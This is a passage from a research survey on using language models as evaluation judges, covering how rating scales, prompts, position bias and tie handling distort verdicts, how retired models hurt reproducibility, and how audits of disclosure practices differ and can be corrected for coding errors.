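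Most of the errors came from one rating scale, which ran from −3 to 3. Judges using it overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, and changing only the scale could move a judge's average by 0.93 points. A likely reason is that judges give harmless sentences 0, meaning neutral, when the correct rating is −3. With this scale excluded, the choice among the others changed toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points on average.

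In a second task, 60 judges decided whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions were correct. On average they were right 96.5% of the time, and the worst judge was right 92.7% of the time. The prompt affected the kind of mistakes they made. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, compared with 52.4% with the longest.

This affects few answers, because a judge with average accuracy makes 21 errors in 600. With the shortest prompt, it would accept about 17 wrong answers and reject four right ones, which would raise the tested model's score by about two percentage points. With the longest prompt, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. A two-point difference could reverse the ranking of two models with close scores if they were judged with different prompts, but it would rarely matter otherwise.

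Lowering the judges' reasoning effort from medium to low had no significant effect on their accuracy, which changed by 0.1 percentage points on average, or on the kind of errors they made. The experiment didn't include judges with reasoning turned off, so it doesn't show whether that setting caused Luna's poor result.

The exam task was also unusually easy for a judge, since the prompt included the correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' verdict as correct for the 553 answers on which at least 90% of the judges agreed. This raises measured accuracy. On the other 47 answers, which people resolved by hand, two judges that were identical except for their model disagreed 36.5% of the time. The small effects may therefore not carry over to tasks where the right verdict is a matter of opinion.

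### Stable verdicts can still be wrong

Some papers support their choice of judge by showing that it gives the same verdict when run again. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested how strong this evidence is. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks: MT-Bench, JudgeBench (which has objectively correct verdicts), and RewardBench (which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one).

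On MT-Bench, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, the highest of the 16 judges tested for both repeat reliability and position bias. But it chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would be near 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a milder bias, at about 62%.

If a paper compared two equally good systems using a judge like Qwen and always put its own system in the favoured position, that system would win about 69% of the comparisons, and repeating the test would give almost the same result. A paper that omits how it ordered the answers could therefore report a clear win for a system that is no better. The risk depends on the judge, and for 17 of the 21 judges the bias was less than six percentage points.

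Stability still has some value. In the experiment by Han and Kim, the two judges that best matched the voters also repeated their verdicts most often. However, Opus, the judge least affected by the order of the answers, ranked the systems less like the voters than Haiku did.

Length bias, a common worry about early judges, was tiny. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. However, Norman and colleagues tested only one prompt and warn against assuming that the problem is solved.

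Norman and colleagues also found that judges' raw agreement with people on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but this can explain only part of it. Their raw percentage excludes ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. In Zheng and colleagues' test, counting ties lowered GPT-4's agreement from 85% to 66%. If all three verdicts are equally likely, 66% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49, close to the values Norman and colleagues report for the better judges. About half of the gap therefore seems to come from how ties are treated.

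A judge's rank on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench were so close that small differences changed ranks a lot, but Llama's kappa also fell from 0.47 on MT-Bench to 0.28 on JudgeBench, while the best judges' kappas rose above 0.8.

#### Error bars that leave out the judge

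Authors who report uncertainty usually account only for the error from testing a limited number of items. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also accounts for variation between judge models and prompt wordings. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones, so a reported margin of error of two percentage points should have been about four to seven.

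Evaluating more items shrinks the reported margin of error but doesn't reduce the judge's bias. Messing found that with more data from Chatbot Arena, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often.

### Which details matter most

Human validation on the paper's own outputs is the most useful detail to report, because it tests the model, version, prompt and scale together. If a paper says only that it used GPT-6 Luna with a given prompt, readers can't tell whether the judge's verdicts resemble people's. Comparing the verdicts with 100 human labels could reveal that they don't. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found such a comparison in only 37.4% of the text-generation papers in their audit that used a language-model judge.

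The choice of judge model also affects results. In the exam task, changing the model altered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average, three times as much as changing the prompt. On the rating tasks, the scale had a slightly larger average effect than the model (0.13 against 0.11 points), mainly because of the −3 to 3 scale. Most papers already name at least the model they test, so the exact version is more often missing.

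The model's version ranks third among the missing details in its effect on results, and it matters nearly as much as the choice of model when a paper reports absolute scores. Guo's experiment allows a direct comparison between the effects of the version and the prompt. Guo removed a sentence asking the judge to be calibrated, replaced it with an explicit acceptance rate of 30%, and separately changed the general instructions in the program that ran the model. None of these changes shifted the share of papers a model accepted by more than 25 percentage points, while the gap between the earlier and later versions stayed between 43 and 79 points throughout.

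Including the judge in the reported uncertainty matters about as much as reporting the judge's version when two systems have close scores, but hardly matters when their scores are far apart. The prompt, the scale and the order of the answers usually matter less, though each can cause a large error in particular cases. The full prompt is still worth publishing because doing so takes little effort and would reveal an unsuitable scale. The difference between low and medium reasoning effort matters least.

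This order is tentative. The experiments used different tasks and measures, and none took published papers that omit a detail, filled it in and checked how many conclusions changed. They show that a missing detail can change results, but not how often this has happened in published papers.

### When the named model is gone

Even when a paper names its judge precisely, the judge may no longer be available to run. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited his own study of how consistently models identify the structure of a prompt. He ran the models through one company's online service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn 10 of the 15 models named in the paper, including four of the eight in its main ranking.

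The task was not judging, and one service's decisions do not show how often models are withdrawn in general. The models were also open, so a reader with suitable hardware may still be able to run a downloaded copy. There is no such copy of a commercial model. Partway through his experiment, Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4, which had scored the Portuguese essays but not the English ones.

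Some models have no exact version to report. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) gives dated identifiers for its OpenAI judges but found none for the Anthropic and Google models it used. It therefore gives the months of access and describes its kappas as measurements at that time. A paper like this could not fully meet the strict definition that Korn and colleagues used in their audit of software engineering papers.

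Disclosure still helps readers when a judge model is no longer available. If two papers name the same version, their scores are more likely to be comparable, and a reader can look for other tests of that version's biases. With the full prompt and the judged answers, a reader can also repeat the evaluation with a current model. If the new judge reaches the same conclusion, the result does not depend on the old judge alone, although both can make the same mistake, as Han and Kim's two best judges did.

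Saved verdicts let readers check much more. Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs, so he could check his conclusions without running any model again. He found that a different but equally reasonable rule for combining repeated runs changed the results of four of the eight models and moved the overall figure by seven percentage points. He also compared the outputs with the correct answers and found that the most consistent models were not always the most accurate. If a paper that uses a judge includes its saved verdicts, readers could recalculate kappa, treat ties differently or collect the human labels that the paper lacks. Han and Kim published all their verdicts because the companies that provide the judge models may retire them.

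Saved verdicts cannot show how the old judge would have scored a new system. Researchers who want to add a system have to use another judge and adjust its scores, for example by having it score some of the old items too. In Sunkavalli's experiment, calibrating the judges against essays with human scores reduced a false drop of 133 points between versions to almost nothing. But this works only if the new judge is generally harsher or milder than the old one. Zhang and Yang point out that adjusting the scores cannot restore the old order if the new judge ranks the items differently, or recover distinctions that the new judge doesn't make.

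## Why the audits' percentages differ and how accurate they are

The audits report very different percentages for what sounds like the same detail. The model's version appears in 16% of software engineering papers and 97% of papers in leading medical journals. The share of papers that check a judge against human or gold labels is 37% in one audit and 70% in another. Some of the variation reflects real differences between fields, but much of it comes from how auditors selected papers, defined items, chose denominators and coded the texts.

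### Which figures readers can compare

| Audit | Papers | Selection | What it counted | Coded by | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloccu and colleagues | 212 | Keywords in five databases | Version, prompts and code in tests of ChatGPT | People | All papers, or preprints and reviewed papers separately |
| de Wynter | 2,054 | Citation rank | Versions, settings and tests in language-model research | Model | Relevant papers with state-of-the-art claims |
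| Gringras and Salahshoor | 4,766 full texts | Keywords in an open catalogue | Configuration of the tested model | Model | Papers to which the detail applied |
| Yang, Feldhus and colleagues | 3,334 | Four conferences, filtered by task | Comparison of judges with people | Models | 433, 679 or 3,334 papers |
| Doğruöz and colleagues | 33 | Keywords in titles and abstracts | Checks of judges, by language | People | All papers |
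| Bean and colleagues | 445 | Keywords at six conferences | Scoring and statistics in benchmarks | People, after screening by a model | All papers |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 12 | Well-known benchmarks | Disclosure of evaluations in general | One person | Fields that applied |
| Korn and colleagues | 286 | Three conferences | Versions and prompts in software tools | People, after screening by models | All papers |
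| Desai and colleagues | 27 | Keywords in eight journals | Validation of labels | People | Papers or 50 tasks |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | 1,603 | Keywords in titles and abstracts | Human annotation | Model | 2,667 tasks |
| Mei and colleagues | 284 | Five conferences, keywords and models | Human evaluation of longer texts | People | All papers |

Only the audits by Yang and colleagues (37%) and Doğruöz and colleagues (70%) count how many papers checked a judge in the narrow sense. The two audits cover the same subject but selected papers differently. The next most comparable figure is the 59% from Desai and colleagues, which concerns labelling, a task similar to judging.

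For model versions, the 16% from Korn and colleagues and the 29% from Balloccu and colleagues are roughly comparable, since both teams required something more specific than "GPT-4". De Wynter's 73% isn't comparable with either. The two audits of human raters are comparable with each other but don't measure how papers describe language-model judges.

### Selection of papers

Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested how much accuracy they lost by using a keyword search. They also drew 3,000 papers at random from the same conferences and years, and 36% of these contained human annotation they could code, compared with 82% of the keyword matches. They would have had to process about 4,400 random papers to collect their 1,603.

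The two samples gave similar results, but the frequencies of some coded values differed significantly. Those differences averaged 5.2 percentage points, and the largest was 18. The bias may well be larger for judges, and it probably explains much of the gap between 70% and 37%, because many of the papers that Doğruöz and colleagues found by keyword were studies of evaluation methods.

Even a random sample can be unrepresentative if it is drawn from an incomplete list. *The novelty exposed* (2026), an audit of technical reports on downloadable language models, started from 171 model architectures in a widely used software library. For 80 of them, the documentation linked to no paper on the preprint server that the auditors used. The remaining architectures led to 64 eligible reports, and the auditors drew 40 of these at random. The sample represents those 64 reports well, but it leaves out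 developers who published no report, and they may disclose the least.

### Definition of an item

Changing only the definition of disclosure can change an audit's figure considerably, even for the same papers. Korn and colleagues count only dated releases, which 16.4% of the papers they read gave. If they also counted names with a parameter count, which 39.2% gave, the share would be between 39% and 56%, depending on how many papers gave both. Counting partly disclosed prompts as well as exact ones would raise the figure for prompts from 57.7% to 69.6%.

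*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) examined 640 software engineering papers for "smells", meaning signs that a study would be hard to reproduce. It found versioning smells, which include missing model identifiers and unspecified versions of other software, in 32.2% of them. About two-thirds of the papers therefore had no versioning smell, a share far above the 16.4% found under the strict rule. The gap probably arises because many papers say only "gpt-3.5", which fails the strict rule but doesn't count as a smell.

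The same audit found "model smells", which include missing prompts and settings, in 9.2% of its 640 papers, although only 13.3% had no smell of any kind. By contrast, Korn and colleagues found no settings at all in about 30% of their papers.

*Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that 50.3% of 177 papers reported the settings used to generate output, whereas Korn and colleagues found at least one setting in 69.9% of the papers they audited. The gap probably comes from the definition, since Korn and colleagues counted any single parameter, or from the choice of papers. The years covered don't explain it. In the audit of 177 papers, the rate rose from 31% in 2023 to 58% in 2025. Applying those yearly rates to the publication years of the papers Korn and colleagues audited, with the 2023 rate standing in for 2022, gives about 49%.

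### Denominators that depend on the answer

The denominator matters most when it depends on what a paper reports. Kunilovskaya and colleagues list agreement values as reported in over 99% of cases, although only about 40% of tasks had any measure of agreement. They drop the value from the list of expected details if a paper names no measure, which probably explains the difference. The 99% would then mean that nearly all papers that name a measure also give its value, which is believable.

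Auditors also have to decide whether a detail is missing or doesn't apply. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave the SWE-bench paper a zero for its harness because the paper describes a procedure for testing models but no agent software. They concede that another auditor could reasonably have marked the field as not applicable. That change would raise the paper's overall score from 0.20 to 0.25.

### People and models as coders

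Some items are hard for any coder. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, the human coders' agreement (alpha) was above 0.8 for facts that papers state outright, such as pay or the name of an agreement measure. It was lower for the raters' expertise and whether guidelines were available, which coders often had to infer.

Two audits allow a rough comparison of model and human coders on an item that papers usually state outright. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who used a model as the coder, found agreement between human raters reported for 42% of tasks from 2022 to 2025. Mei and colleagues, who coded by hand, found it reported in 46% of papers from 2024 and 2025. The similar percentages are reassuring, though the samples differ and two errors could have cancelled out.

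Auditors can also divide the work between models and people. Korn and colleagues used three models only to screen papers, and people then read every paper the models kept. A paper kept by mistake therefore added reading time but didn't distort the percentages. In a test, the models individually found between 78% and 95% of the relevant papers, and together they found 98%.

### Correcting a percentage for coding errors

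If auditors know how often their coder is wrong, they can estimate the true share of papers with a feature. They need the coder's sensitivity, $s$, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, $t$, the share of papers without the feature that the coder correctly leaves unflagged. If the true share is $p$, the observed share $q$ combines correct finds and false alarms:

$$q = ps + (1-p)(1-t)$$

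Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

Yang and colleagues found a comparison between judge and people in 58.7% of the papers that used both. On a sample of 90 papers, their model agreed with human coders 88.9% of the time about whether such a comparison existed. Assuming that sensitivity and specificity both equal 0.889, the true share is

$$p = \frac{0.587+0.889-1}{0.889+0.889-1} \approx 0.61$$

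The correction is small, but the assumption behind it is only illustrative. An agreement rate of 88.9% implies about 48 errors among the 433 papers, but it doesn't show how many were missed comparisons and how many were false alarms. The true share would be 70% if all 48 were missed comparisons and 48% if all were false alarms. Missed comparisons seem more likely, because the conversion from PDF lost most tables.

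When sensitivity and specificity are equal, coding errors move the observed share towards 50%, so correcting for them moves it away from 50%. De Wynter's 73% for model versions, coded with 82% accuracy, becomes 86%, and the 25% for statistical tests, coded with 89% accuracy, becomes 18%. These corrected figures are also rough, because de Wynter measured accuracy on a wider set of papers and the coder could answer "not applicable".

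The correction grows quickly as accuracy falls. At 75% accuracy, the cut-off that Mei and colleagues set for reporting their model's answers, an observed share of 30% would correspond to a true share of 10%. At 50%, the formula's denominator is zero, and the true share can't be estimated from the observed share.

#### Errors in the denominator

The 37% validation rate for papers with a judge also depends on whether those papers really used one. In the hand-coded sample, the pipeline flagged every paper that used a judge (recall 1.0), but about one in six of the papers it flagged had not used one (precision 0.84).

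If the same precision applies to the 679 papers in the final set, about 570 of them used a judge. If those include all 254 papers with a comparison, the validation rate rises from 37% to about 45%.

Both assumptions are illustrative. Yang and colleagues measured precision before filtering papers by task, which removed some false positives, so the real precision is probably higher. Some of the 254 may be false positives, for example if the "judge" was a trained metric that the authors had compared with human ratings. If false positives are as common among the 254 as among the other papers, the rate stays at 37%.

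The precision is uncertain because it is based on few papers. Together with the published agreement rate, it implies that the pipeline flagged only about 31 of the 110 papers, about 26 of them correctly. The 95% interval for the precision is 67% to 93%, so under the same assumptions as before, the validation rate could be from 40% to 56%.

### How much sample size matters

A share from a small sample is uncertain even if the coding is perfect. The intervals below use Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" calculation:

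$$\frac{q+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of papers, $q$ is the observed share, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Papers | Example | 95% interval | Interval if the share were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 fully disclosed their inference settings (17%) | 5–45% | 25–75% |
| 33 | 23 checked the judge against human or gold labels (70%) | 53–83% | 34–66% |
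| 679 | 254 compared the judge with people (37%) | 34–41% | 46–54% |

With twelve papers, the interval is too wide to distinguish a rare practice from a fairly common one. None of the eight agent papers disclosed its costs, but even that result is compatible with a true disclosure rate of up to about 32%.

The intervals for 33 and 679 papers don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between 70% and 37%. But the formula for these intervals assumes random sampling, and none of the three samples is random. Moghadasi and Ghaderi picked famous benchmarks, while Yang and colleagues kept every paper that passed their filters.

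For the largest sample, coding errors limit accuracy more than sample size does. The illustrative correction for these errors gives 45%, which is outside the interval of 34–41%. Reading thousands more papers with the same pipeline would narrow the interval but would not correct the coding errors.

### The objection to automated extraction

An audit that uses a language model to read papers relies on the kind of tool it examines. If researchers shouldn't trust a judge's verdicts without checking them, readers have equal reason to doubt a model's classification of a paper as having no human validation. De Wynter accepts this standard for the audit itself, writing that without a check of the evaluator "the results should be deemed unreliable".

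These auditors, including de Wynter, Yang and colleagues, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues, report human checks, which is what the audits ask of authors who use a judge. The hand-coded audits by Korn and colleagues and by Doğruöz and colleagues provide less, since neither reports how often its coders agreed. Readers therefore can't apply the correction formula to their figures.

The task is also easier to verify than most judging, because a model that reports a version number can quote the sentence containing it, and anyone can look that sentence up. A quotation can't settle whether an answer deserves 7 or 8 out of 10. It also can't prove that a detail is missing, and missing details are what these audits mainly count.

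Cost is another reason to use models, and without automation most audits of about 2,000 papers would not exist. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that hand-coding their 41 papers cost €6,300 in staff time, or about €150 per paper. The model processed 1,995 papers for €8,300, or about €4 each.

Agreement between models is a weaker safeguard than a human check because it can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. In *The novelty exposed*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol coded each report separately and had to support every value with a quotation and a page number. When the auditors matched the two models' lists of claims, 51 claims appeared in both and 53 in only one. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled the differences. The auditors chose it because it belongs to neither coder's model family and its developer had no report in the sample, which reduces the risk of favouritism.

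*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) lists errors in model-based extraction among its limitations, but without an error rate, readers can't tell how far off its percentages might be.

Auditors can also misreport the models they use. Mei and colleagues identify their coder as GPT-4o-mini-2025-04-16, which looks like an exact version. But OpenAI released a different model, o4-mini, on that date, so the name may mix up the two. An auditor who counts dated versions would still record this one as disclosed.

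*PRISMA-LLM* (2026), a reporting framework for literature reviews that use language models, covers much of what readers need, including the judge's version, the human labels used for calibration, the results of agreement checks, the proportion of outputs that people reviewed and whether they did so independently. For audits, the most useful addition would be separate counts of missed features and false alarms for each item. With those counts for their 90 papers, Yang and colleagues could have replaced the range of 48% to 70% with a much narrower estimate.
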